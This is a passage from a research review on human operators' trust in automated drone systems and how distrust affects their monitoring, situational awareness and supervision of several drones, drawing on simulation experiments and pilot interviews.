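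The link looks stronger in Patton's separate analysis of eye movements, where the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This is the closest thing in the review to direct support for the idea that distrust goes with closer watching.

But the average comes from just three correlations. Two of them, −0.25 and −0.27, are from the same 35 people, and the third, −0.41, is from six. Counting each group once and weighting by its size gives about −0.28, but 41 people are slightly too few to rule out a correlation of zero. Patton also left out a study of 45 people in which those who trusted the automation more also sought more information before accepting its advice (a correlation of +0.35). There is a case for excluding it, because participants had to click to see the information, which takes more effort than a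 glance. Including it would weaken Patton's average to −0.14.

These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether one operator watches more closely when their trust falls. Experiments that raised workload come closer to answering that, but the results Patton describes are mixed. In one, by Zhang and Yang, people looked at the automated task less as workload rose, but their trust did not change. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted it less but still looked at it less, presumably because they were too busy to act on their doubts.

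An experiment with drones fits better with the simple account that distrust makes operators watch more closely. In Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, 30 students searched for red dots in the views from several drones during a 20-minute mission. An automated aid detected 90 per cent of the targets for half the students and 50 per cent for the rest. The experimenters told the first group that their drones had new sensors and the second that theirs were old or worn out. Students with the poorer aid reported less trust and spent longer looking at the drones' own camera views. Measures of trust and looking were moderately correlated.

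The students might have looked longer regardless of how they felt about the aid, because it left them to find half the targets themselves. The published results are also preliminary and cover only the missions with four drones, not those with two.

### Trust and the decision to use automation

Ranes and colleagues found no relationship between reported trust and the use of automation among 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The experiment used a general aviation simulation rather than drones. The aviators handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any of these to the automation at any time, and a prompt invited them to do so if their performance dropped. Each of the four trials lasted about five minutes. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent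 reliable in the other two.

The aviators filled in one questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation and another, after each trial, on their trust in this system. Neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. They used the 90 per cent reliable automation no more than the 70 per cent reliable version.

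The type of task and the operators' workload mattered more. Operators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than the other tasks, and more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted prompts and 15.9 when they didn't.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a correlation as weak as the 0.15 in Patton's review. The researchers also suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels of reliability good enough. The study defined "reliance" as the share of time the automation was on, and "compliance" as turning it on after a prompt. An aviator who let the automation do the tracking task but watched it closely would have scored high on reliance while not relying on it at all in Meyer's sense.

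There is slight evidence that distrust made the aviators watch the automation more closely. Those who used the automation more performed better but did not rate their workload as any lower. Ranes and colleagues think these aviators may have kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. The experimenters recorded eye movements that could show whether this is true, but did not analyse them for the report.

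Trust might predict use so poorly partly because people also consider how well they could do the job themselves. In Patton's own experiments, which did not involve drones, people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. A patrol operator who thinks the autopilot is mediocre may still leave it on if they think they would steer worse in a crosswind. Another who admires the autopilot may switch it off because they enjoy flying and are good at it.

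### The order in which people look

Most of these studies ask how long people look at a display. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, instead examined how predictably people's eyes move from one display to another. The usual formula for gaze transition entropy is

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>ij</sub>,

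where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of looks that go to display i, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that someone looking at display i will look at display j next.

If a patrol operator always looks at the map, then the video, then the gauges, then the map again, each look determines the next, so H is 0. If the operator is instead equally likely to go from any display to either of the other two, H is 1. A third of the looks go to the gauges in both cases, so entropy measures how unpredictable the order of looks is, not how much the operator looks at each display.

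Yamani and colleagues reanalysed eye movements from an earlier experiment led by Tetsuya Sato, in which people monitored a system while doing other tasks, again not with drones. People with more trust in the automation's performance moved their eyes more randomly. They found no such link with trust based on how the automation works or on what its designers intended. In the 2025 experiment by Sato and colleagues, only trust based on performance grew with experience.

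A predictable gaze pattern isn't always a good one. An operator who looks back and forth between the map and the video, and never at the gauges, also has an entropy of 0. Distrustful people may check the displays methodically while trusting people let their eyes roam, but an operator convinced that the signal gauge is faulty might alternate just as predictably between that gauge and the map, and overlook the battery.

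## Does closer watching raise situational awareness?

An operator who watches one thing more closely usually learns more about it, but can end up knowing less about everything else. Suppose the patrol operator stops trusting the software's battery estimate and starts reading the battery and wind gauges every minute to work out for themselves whether the drone can get home. They now know how much charge is left, but they could miss someone walking through the main gate while they do the sums.

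### One gauge or the whole mission

The operator in this example now knows more about one component (local awareness) but may know less overall about what matters to the patrol (mission-wide awareness).

In a hypothetical case where each battery check takes 15 seconds, checking every minute uses a quarter of the operator's time, while checking every ten minutes uses 2.5 per cent. An intruder who crosses the camera's view in ten seconds would have a one in twelve chance of crossing entirely during a check if checks are every minute, and a one in 120 chance if they are every ten minutes.

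A single awareness score can hide this trade-off. Suppose a SAGAT test has two questions about the battery and eight about everything else. A trusting operator who gets one battery question and six of the others right scores seven out of ten, the same as a suspicious operator who gets both battery questions and five of the others right.

Whether mission-wide awareness falls depends on what the operator would otherwise have looked at. Extra glances at the battery don't reduce it if they replace glances at an empty corner of the map. In the simulation by Wickens and colleagues, the extra glances at the gauges seem to have taken time away from the camera view.

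Handling one aircraft can also affect what operators remember about the others. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tracked the eyes of five military helicopter pilots as they assigned tasks to up to seven simulated drones. The pilots were occasionally told to look at a particular drone. Those who knew where it was looked there almost at once, while those who were less sure tended to look first at whatever they had dealt with most recently. The evidence is tentative, with only five pilots and eight such instructions each, but it is consistent with attention to one thing crowding out others.

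### Failing automation in a Beijing simulation

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload*, measured trust, gaze, workload and awareness in the same 20 students at Beijing Jiaotong University. To represent a drone operator's work, the researchers used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of four abstract tasks on one screen, rather than a simulated drone flight.

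The students always did one task by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting crosshair on a target. Automation normally handled the other three: responding to warning lights and gauges, setting radio frequencies, and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. When the automation failed, the students had to do its work themselves.

Each student completed ten six-minute trials in random order. The automation worked throughout one trial. In the other nine, the researchers varied which functions failed and whether they failed for one, two or three one-minute periods. They froze each trial once at a random moment to ask SAGAT questions, and asked more when it ended. Students then rated their trust on a scale from 12 to 84 and their workload on a scale that went up to 126.

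| Functions that failed | One-minute failures | Trust | Workload | Tracking error | SAGAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 19.4 | 71.9 |
| Warning lights and gauges | 1 | 58.1 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 64.4 |
| Warning lights and gauges | 2 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 20.4 | 63.1 |
| Warning lights and gauges | 3 | 58.1 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 66.3 |
| Those and the radio | 1 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 68.1 |
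| Those and the radio | 2 | 49.1 | 42.5 | 20.7 | 66.3 |
| Those and the radio | 3 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 21.6 | 65.0 |
| All three | 1 | 52.5 | 43.9 | 20.0 | 68.8 |
| All three | 2 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| All three | 3 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 21.8 | 68.8 |

Trust fell sharply as failures became more frequent and affected more functions. The students also looked less at the crosshair and more at the warning lights and the radio, and their tracking got slightly worse. But their awareness did not change significantly with how often failures occurred (p = 0.272) or how many functions they affected (p = 0.251). Students trusted the automation least when all three functions failed three times, yet their awareness in that trial was about average. The researchers excluded one student because of poor eye-tracking data and say they analysed the other 19, but their statistics for trust, workload and awareness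 appear to include all 20.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the task suited SAGAT poorly. It consisted mostly of short, random, largely unrelated events, and a failure had no lasting consequences. A student who noticed a red light learned only to click on it. On a real patrol, a strong headwind drains the battery, which limits how far the drone can go, so an operator who notices the wind can understand and predict much else.

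The failures also gave students a reason besides suspicion to look at the equipment. When the radio automation stopped working, for example, they had to look at the radio to set the frequency by hand. The shift in gaze is therefore poor evidence that distrust leads to closer watching, and the awareness scores don't measure the effect of watching working automation more closely out of doubt. The random order of the trials makes the comparison even less clear, since some students reached the trial without failures after several trials with them and may still have been wary.

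### What a null result leaves open

Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with a moderate effect. Awareness averaged 71.9 in the trial without failures and about 66 in the other nine. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the true difference could be anything from a 14-point fall to a two-point rise. Each question was apparently worth 12.5 points, so the fall could have been as large as one question in eight. The result is less compatible with a large rise, which we would expect if distrust made people more aware.

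The timing of the questions could also have hidden an effect. When the automation failed for only one minute of a six-minute trial, a random freeze had a one in six chance of falling during the failure. Students may also have learned more about the functions that failed and less about the rest, and these changes could have cancelled out in the published score, which is a total.

### Lowering trust without changing the software

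A cleaner experiment would change only the operators' trust. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) came close to this. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 48 people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles, one of them armed, in two 20-minute missions. The vehicles searched land and water for hidden targets. Software assigned vehicles to tasks, and the operator could add search tasks or ask for a new plan.

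After training, a third of the participants read a passage designed to raise their trust in the scheduling software, a third read one designed to lower it, and the rest read neither. Clare measured awareness with chat-window questions about the mission and with other messages containing clues about whether unidentified targets were hostile, which operators could use to relabel the targets.

| Measure | Negative passage | No passage | Positive passage |
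|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the missions (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| Chat questions answered correctly | 58.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Unidentified targets relabelled correctly | 60.9% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

Neither measure of awareness differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.191 and p = 0.779). If anything, the people with the least trust knew slightly less than those with the most. The negative passage didn't significantly lower trust compared with no passage, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of raising trust. The chat score is also crude because it seems to be based on three questions per mission.

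The relabelling measure was sensitive enough to detect the effect of a delayed graph, however. In one of each person's two missions, Clare delayed a graph of how much ground the vehicles had covered, and correct relabelling fell from 71.4 to 52.6 per cent. Clare could not explain why the delay had this effect. Trust was nearly the same in both missions, and accuracy on the chat questions didn't change.

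The group that read the negative passage flew 11 of the 14 missions in which operators destroyed a friendly target or broke the rules on when to fire. Its members also took 61 per cent longer than the positive group to answer one chat message and 46 per cent longer to answer another. Clare thinks they probably had less attention to spare and so missed or misread the rules. That is plausible, but the groups did not differ significantly in how busy they were, how they rated their workload or how fast they completed three other side tasks. Each person flew two missions, so the 11 missions could have involved as few as six people.

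Lower trust may have helped people who played video games at least once a week. Those who had read the negative passage asked for new plans and created search tasks more often than those who had read the positive one, and covered about 10 per cent more ground. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the published account of the experiment, emphasises this gain. But it comes from comparing five people with six, and it was not statistically significant in Clare's main analysis (p = 0.086). Across all 48 participants, the passages made no difference to the area covered. Area covered also measures performance rather than situational awareness, and the gamers may have covered more ground by intervening more, without knowing more about the mission.

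### More awareness without more suspicion

In some studies, awareness rose along with trust. *Facilitating operator interaction with quality of surveillance multi-robot systems*, a University of Alabama dissertation, tested a way for one person to work with several surveillance drones. Cues about place and time in the environment helped the operator see the reasons for the drones' actions. The cues increased trust and awareness and lowered workload, without making performance worse.

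A better display can also raise awareness without making operators suspicious. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones for hazards using visual signals, touch signals or both. They reported more awareness with touch signals, but no more workload. However, these were self-ratings, which often don't match SAGAT scores.

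People who watch less may even understand the automation better. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers at work and found that those who reported understanding their automated system better, and trusting it more, monitored it less and intervened less. If the same is true of drones, an operator who knows that the patrol software sends the drone home when it loses contact may rarely check the route but still predict it well, while a suspicious operator who doesn't know this could watch the map closely and still be surprised when the drone turns back.

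The effect of trust may also depend on how much the automation does. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tested how accurately people worked when they took a task back from automation, though not with drones. When the automation did less of the work, people were more accurate after their trust had risen. An earlier study found the opposite with more extensive automation. One explanation is that people's trust in the simpler automation grew as they learned to predict when it would make mistakes.

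### When distrust should help

Distrust is most likely to improve operators' situational awareness when they have attention to spare, the fault is visible in the raw data, they suspect the right component, and they keep using the automation where it works.

On a quiet patrol, an operator can read the battery gauge between sweeps of the video and miss very little, but during an urgent radio call, reading it competes for attention with the call, the video and the map. In the simulation by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed faults only when they were busy. *Roboleader*, an experiment with ground robots, also found that people had significantly worse awareness when they supervised eight robots instead of four. Busy operators may also stop acting on their doubts. One of Clare's participants wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the scheduler.

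Watching more closely doesn't help if the display contains the same error as the automation. For example, if someone transmits a false satellite-navigation signal, the map might show the drone above the fence when it is really above a road, and checking the map more often won't reveal the error. In the earlier formula, the chance d that this check finds the fault is close to zero, so the check isn't worthwhile however suspicious the operator is. Comparing the map with the video could reveal the problem if the picture is clear enough, because the camera doesn't depend on the navigation signal. But most of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's viewers looked at the video of the supposed person, or wanted to, and still trusted the drone's detection.

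Operators also need to distrust the right component. After several false reports of people by the fence, an operator who distrusts the whole drone may waste time checking the autopilot instead of the detection software. Experienced operators can sometimes avoid this. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones for errors, and one unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others. But four aircraft are probably easier to tell apart than four functions of the same aircraft. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's experiment, an aid's false alarms apparently made students less willing to rely on its silence, although its silence was completely reliable.

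The kind of error operators expect may matter as much as how often errors occur. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* tested people managing four ground robots with a software agent prone either to false alarms or to misses. The type of error affected their situational awareness and how well they detected targets and edited routes.

An operator who rightly doubts the detection software can still respond badly, for example by switching off the autopilot too. Steering by hand then takes attention they need to check the video. It would be better to leave the autopilot on and check the video after each alert. Clare's gamers did something similar when they kept using the scheduler but gave it more guidance. By contrast, in the second RoboLeader experiment by Wright and colleagues, people who could see more of the raw data caught most of the bad recommendations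 but also rejected nearly a third of the good ones.

### What distrust costs

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of trust in supervisory control, notes that operators who lack trust in automation have to work harder to verify what it reports, and may neglect or misjudge critical information as a result. Research on automated driving supports the link between low trust and greater effort. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust looked at the driving-related areas more often than drivers with high trust and reported a heavier workload. Their pupils were also larger at first, which is consistent with greater mental effort.

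Wang and colleagues also conclude that losing trust itself made the students' work feel harder. In their mediation analysis, the fall in trust accounts for about 75 per cent of the effect of failure frequency on workload and 66.5 per cent of the effect of failure extent. Those shares seem too high, because the students had to do by hand whatever the automation had stopped doing. Students rated trust and workload after the same trial, so a low trust rating may simply reflect a trial that went badly. Hard work could also have made them trust the automation less. The researchers' suggestion that designers should increase trust to reduce workload is therefore risky, because the students would have had the same manual work to do however much they trusted the automation.

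Distrustful operators may also intervene when the automation is working well. For example, the patrol software might choose a long route home to avoid a headwind, and an operator who thinks the route is a mistake might send the drone straight into the wind. Thirty-five per cent of Clare's participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the scheduler. Clare points out that the scheduler may have been accounting for things they had not considered, such as a vehicle's speed or need for fuel.

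*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that such interventions can be harmful. Software prompted operators at one of three rates to consider new plans for a network of unmanned vehicles. Operators who ignored these prompts and demanded new plans in rapid succession increased their own workload and made the vehicles perform worse. Operators with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general also tended to perform poorly, which is some evidence that distrust was involved, although the researchers did not try to change anyone's trust. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and did better. In Clare's later experiment, gamers seemed to do better when they intervened more, so the right amount of intervention probably depends on how good the software's plans are and how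 much the operator can improve them.

Operators may also give up on useful automation altogether. An operator who turns off the battery monitor because of its false alarms also loses its correct ones.

Operators who leave an alarm on despite frequent false alerts may respond too slowly when it is right. In the simulation by Wickens and colleagues, frequent false alarms made busy pilots about twelve seconds slower to look at the gauges after an alert. That delay hardly matters for a slowly draining battery, but it could be too long if another aircraft is approaching.

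Ignoring alerts can have benefits too. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* asked student pilots to do a tracking task resembling flight control while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less and their tracking improved. Ignoring the mostly false warnings may have left them more attention for tracking, but it also put them at risk of missing a real one.

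## What changes when one person supervises several drones?

Suppose the airfield buys three more patrol drones but keeps a single operator. Each drone has its own battery, radio link, video feed and route, so each gets less of the operator's attention, however much the operator trusts it. Distrust also becomes harder to act on, because when one drone makes a mistake, the operator has to decide whether to watch only that drone more closely or all four.

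### The time between checks

Suppose checking one drone takes t seconds, and the operator can spend a fraction f of their time on checks. An operator who checks n drones in turn gets back to each one every

T = n × t / f

seconds. In the following invented example, a check takes 15 seconds, and radio calls and other work take up half of the operator's time. Each drone develops one fault every ten hours, and the operator has one minute to spot it on the gauges before it does any harm.

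| Drones | Time between checks on each | Chance of spotting a fault in time | Faults in ten hours | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 minute | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 minutes | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 minutes | 25% | 8 | 6 |

When an operator goes from supervising four drones to eight, the number of faults doubles but the number the operator misses triples. The operator is equally diligent in both cases, so trust in the automation doesn't explain the increase in missed faults.

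The real figures could easily be worse, because an operator who comes back to a drone after two minutes has to remember where it was going and why. If that adds five seconds to each check, the gap between checks with four drones grows from 120 seconds to 160. The operator also needs to know where the drones are relative to each other, and the number of pairs that could collide rises from six with four drones to 28 with eight.

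Alerts can save the operator many checks, but some faults raise no alert, and an operator with eight drones has little time to look for them. Even an operator who distrusts the software may end up treating the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 participants, five of whom had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, search a simulated city for tornado survivors and deliver supplies to them. In 12-minute missions, participants gave each drone about 8.6 instructions, or one every 84 seconds, when they had four drones, and 5.4, or one every 135 seconds, when they had eight. The number of drones doubled, but total instructions rose only from about 34 to 43 per mission. On average, participants used only seven of the eight drones to deliver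 supplies.

Participants' trust did not differ detectably between the two kinds of mission, so the drones probably got less attention simply because there were more of them. Participants also found fewer of the 20 survivors with eight drones (83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent), but the search area was almost twice as large, which would have made survivors harder to find anyway. Instructions are also an imperfect measure of attention, because someone might watch a drone closely without giving it any.

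How many drones one person can handle depends on the job. Hartzler and colleagues cite research that puts the limit at four actively controlled drones. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, cites studies in which people tracked targets better with two vehicles but struggled with three or more. It also describes a simulation in which four vehicles overloaded the operator for most of the mission, even in calm conditions, and particularly when the operator had to communicate.

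US rules on operating several drones at once were changing in 2026. Part 107, the existing Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for small commercial drones, requires a waiver for a pilot to operate more than one at a time. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) includes a new rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight in its list of the agency's steps. The FAA sent the final version of this rule, Part 108, for government review on 10 July, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). This review is one of the last stages before publication. The proposed version would let a "flight coordinator" monitor several drones at once, according to *part 108 explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute.

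### Should one bad drone lower trust in the rest?

An operator supervising several drones can lose trust in all of them when one makes mistakes (system-wide trust) or judge each drone on its own record (component-specific trust). Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes earlier research in which a single unreliable aid lowered people's trust in similar aids that were working well. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion.

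The difference matters for awareness because it affects where the operator looks. In the example above, the operator of four drones can make 20 checks every ten minutes. Suppose one drone has eight faults in the time that the other three have one each. An operator who spreads the checks evenly looks at each drone every two minutes and spots about half of the 11 faults.

If the operator instead gives ten of the checks to the bad drone, they look at it every minute and spot all eight of its faults. They check each of the other drones only every three minutes, so on average they spot one of their three faults combined. That makes nine faults out of 11 instead of five or six, with no extra work.

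When one of four drones is unreliable, an operator with system-wide trust, who judges the drones as a group, wastes checks on the good ones and watches the bad one too little. An operator who becomes suspicious of all four might make more checks in total, but would have less time for the radio and other tasks. If trust in each drone depends on how well the group is doing, the three good drones could also make the operator trust the bad one too much.

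But judging the drones together is sometimes right. If all four run the same detection software and one mistakes a tarpaulin for a person, the others would probably make the same mistake. A worn-out battery in one drone is a much weaker reason to doubt the batteries in the rest. Shaw similarly suggests that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the components differ.

### Experiments in which distrust seemed to spread

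In Shaw's experiment, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones that flew to their targets without help. Software labelled the vehicles in each drone's photographs as enemy or friendly. The students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. The labels were always right for some students, but for others one drone's labels were right only 70 per cent of the time. Some students in each group were told how accurate each drone was and got feedback after every decision, while the rest got neither.

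When one of the four drones was unreliable and students had no information about accuracy, they trusted all four about equally and checked each one's photographs about equally often. Students who had the information gave trust ratings that better matched each drone's reliability, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate.

The uninformed students may have trusted the drones equally because they didn't know which one was making mistakes, so their equal trust is weak evidence of contagion. If the drones photographed equal numbers of targets, only 7.5 per cent of all the labels were wrong. To identify the unreliable drone, a student would have had to check many photographs and remember which drone had taken each one.

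Better evidence comes from *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), which may be an earlier account of the same experiment. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the perfectly accurate drones as less trustworthy, even when they had information about performance. Here distrust did make them look at the raw data more. They were more likely to check the software's labels and spent longer on the photographs, but they apparently gained nothing from it, since their decisions were less accurate.

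Even when a person supervises only two drones, one drone's poor reliability seems to affect how they treat the other. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones flying to their destinations while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared reliabilities of 60 and 90 per cent, and errors that were mostly false alarms with errors that were mostly misses. A drone with low reliability made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

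Participants had only two drones to compare and should have been able to tell them apart fairly easily, so confusion about which one was failing is a less convincing explanation here. However, the other task may have left them too busy to keep track of each drone separately. They may also have used the good drone less without watching it more.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues tracked the eyes of 96 people as they monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, under both high and low workload. Participants divided their attention almost evenly among the displays throughout the experiment and were about equally good at detecting failures on all three.

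When people catch the same share of errors on every display, most of the errors they miss are on the least reliable one. If each display made 100 decisions and people caught 80 per cent of the errors, they would miss six on the least reliable display and one on the most reliable. Participants also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Operators make the unprompted checks that catch misses less often as the number of drones grows.

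Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust the whole system by default. This is plausible, but people can divide their attention evenly without trusting everything equally. Someone might know that the left-hand display is the least reliable and still look from left to right out of habit. Switching to a better order takes planning, and participants may not have thought it worth the effort.

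### Why the fighter pilots may have differed

The main evidence against contagion is the fighter-pilot study that PsyPost covered, published in a journal as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues. Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

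Mator and Piper describe the experiment's design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides prepared during data collection. The unreliable drone fell behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report this, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target. Pilots then said which drone, if any, had made an error, and rated their trust and how mentally demanding the task had been with each drone.

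Experience may be one reason the pilots' distrust didn't spread. Fighter pilots are used to flying in formation and may be good at keeping track of how each aircraft is doing. But no students took the same test, so the study can't show that experience made the difference.

The pilots also knew which drone had failed, because they noticed it or heard from the battle manager. Shaw's uninformed students didn't have this information. This explanation has better support than experience does, because Shaw compared people with and without the information, and those who had it gave more component-specific trust ratings. But it can't be the full explanation, because distrust still spread among the informed participants that Walliser and colleagues describe.

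The fault was also mild. A drone that briefly lags behind and recovers gives a pilot little reason to doubt the other three. Mistaking friendly vehicles for enemies nearly a third of the time is more alarming, especially if the other drones use the same kind of software.

The pilots' choice of drone for the attack is a poor test of whether distrust of one drone spreads to the others, because it shows which drone a pilot trusts most but not how much. Suppose a pilot's trust falls from six to two out of seven for the drone that lagged, and from six to four for the other three. The pilot would still choose one of those three, even though distrust had spread to them. The trust ratings don't have this problem, but asking pilots to name the faulty drone before rating their trust may have encouraged them to contrast it with the rest.

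The study had only 13 pilots, so it could also have missed a moderate fall in trust. Lyons told PsyPost that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the work. The experiments may therefore disagree less than they appear to. People seem to judge drones separately when they can easily see which one is failing, and less so when they have to work it out.

The researchers also tried to make the drones seem more distinct. In some scenarios all four were one type, either "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each, with hints that their capabilities differed. This did not significantly affect the pilots' trust. Lyons suggested that the pilots may not have had enough reason during the mission to care which type they were using.

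Trust ratings don't show where the pilots looked. The pilots did find the unreliable drone more demanding than the other three, as we would expect if they watched it more closely. Watching it more closely would be a good use of attention as long as they still monitored the others, but the study didn't establish whether they did.

### Too busy, too tired or too trusting?

An operator with several drones may stop looking at some of them because they trust the software, have too much to do, or are tired. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) provides evidence about workload. At the University of Central Florida, 101 students supervised four simulated drones for an hour. They counted the diamonds among other shapes on a photograph and, in a harder task, distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones that differed slightly in width and barrel length.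 Software recommended an answer for each task and was right 80 per cent of the time.

Some students had about six tasks a minute and others about 14, with the extra work coming from messages, status lights and similar distractions. The busier students left an average of 8.4 pictures unopened for each kind of task, compared with 3.9 for the others. Their average for the tank pictures alone was 12. They also answered correctly less often (77 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent). Both groups trusted the software about equally (p = 0.77), so differences in trust can't explain why the busier students opened fewer pictures.

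The busier students followed the software's advice about the tanks less often, 70 per cent of the time instead of 75. Lin sees this as a worrying sign that people neglect automation when they most need it. But part of the drop may come from the scoring. In half of the conditions, students had to approve each recommendation, and a picture that timed out counted as advice not followed. Students who ran out of time would therefore look more sceptical than they were.

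In the other conditions, the software carried out its recommendation unless the student overruled it in time. Designers might use this approach to let one person supervise more drones. Students left more pictures unopened with this arrangement (7.1 versus 5.1), but did not report more trust or a lower workload. They may have sensibly put off pictures that the software would deal with anyway.

Their accuracy did not change significantly either, but a student could have got a normal score without looking at the pictures. The software alone would have been right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the students were with its help.

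Lin also found no significant correlation between students' trust in the software for each task and how often they followed its advice. The correlations were 0.12 for the diamonds and 0.09 for the tanks. Both are close to the average of 0.15 in Patton's review of trust and dependence, and a study of about 100 people is too small to distinguish a correlation that weak from zero.

Researchers at the same university studied fatigue by running the simulator for two hours with only about two tasks a minute. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for 64 students and 87 per cent of the time for another 67. Both groups felt much less engaged by the end and left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes.

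Trust in the software probably doesn't explain this neglect. The software in this experiment did nothing until the student responded, so even a student who trusted it completely had to open each picture and confirm the answer. Fatigue or boredom is a more likely explanation. In the French experiment, people's minds wandered more over time whether or not they trusted the autopilot.

The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Students with the 60 per cent reliable software identified tanks fairly consistently for 45 minutes, did worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller and shorter with the more reliable software. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have prompted a final effort. If so, they could still do the task during the hour of poorer performance but had lost the motivation to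 do it well.

On the tank task, students followed the software's advice less as time went on, especially when it was often wrong. At first they followed it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, to save effort. They suggest that weighing up the advice felt like one more job, so tired students ignored it. The students may also have been answering carelessly, since random answers will often disagree with software that is usually right.

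These results don't rule out complacency among operators who spend months with a reliable fleet. The students had used the software for a few hours at most, and even the better version was wrong about one time in eight. The simulator also put pictures from all four drones into shared queues, so the number of unopened pictures doesn't show which drones the students neglected.

Counting how often an operator checks each drone would help show whether fatigue, workload or excessive trust is reducing their monitoring. Tired operators would probably check every drone less often and improve after a break. Busy operators would probably neglect whatever seems least urgent and catch up when the workload drops. Operators who trust the drones too much would probably neglect mainly those with the best records, and a break shouldn't change that. This last pattern would be hard to see if one unreliable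 drone made the operator distrust the whole fleet, because the operator would then watch the reliable drones just as closely.

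## What do drone pilots and accident investigations report?

Most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and many tested students who faced no consequences if a simulated drone crashed. Official accident reports and interviews with working pilots cover real flights. They give a better idea of how pilots come to trust or doubt automation on the job, but nobody controlled the conditions or measured the pilots' trust at the time.

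### When pilots step in

Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones for *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025). Five served in the Royal Air Force (RAF) and four worked for companies. They had logged an average of 527 hours on such drones, and most had also flown crewed aircraft. Each described one occasion when they had decided to intervene in highly automated flight and one when the drone's systems had prompted them to. None of these events ended in a crash.

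Nine pilots intervened on their own initiative. Three were avoiding bad weather, one was avoiding other aircraft and two were correcting input errors. Only the other three were dealing with a failure that the drone had not yet reported, which is the kind an operator with automation bias misses. When the system prompted the intervention, the most common reason was a failed air data sensor, which four pilots described.

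Pilots said they often noticed trouble because the drone did something unexpected, such as descending when it should have stayed level. Noticing trouble this way depends on projection, because pilots need some idea of what the drone should do next to recognize when it does something else.

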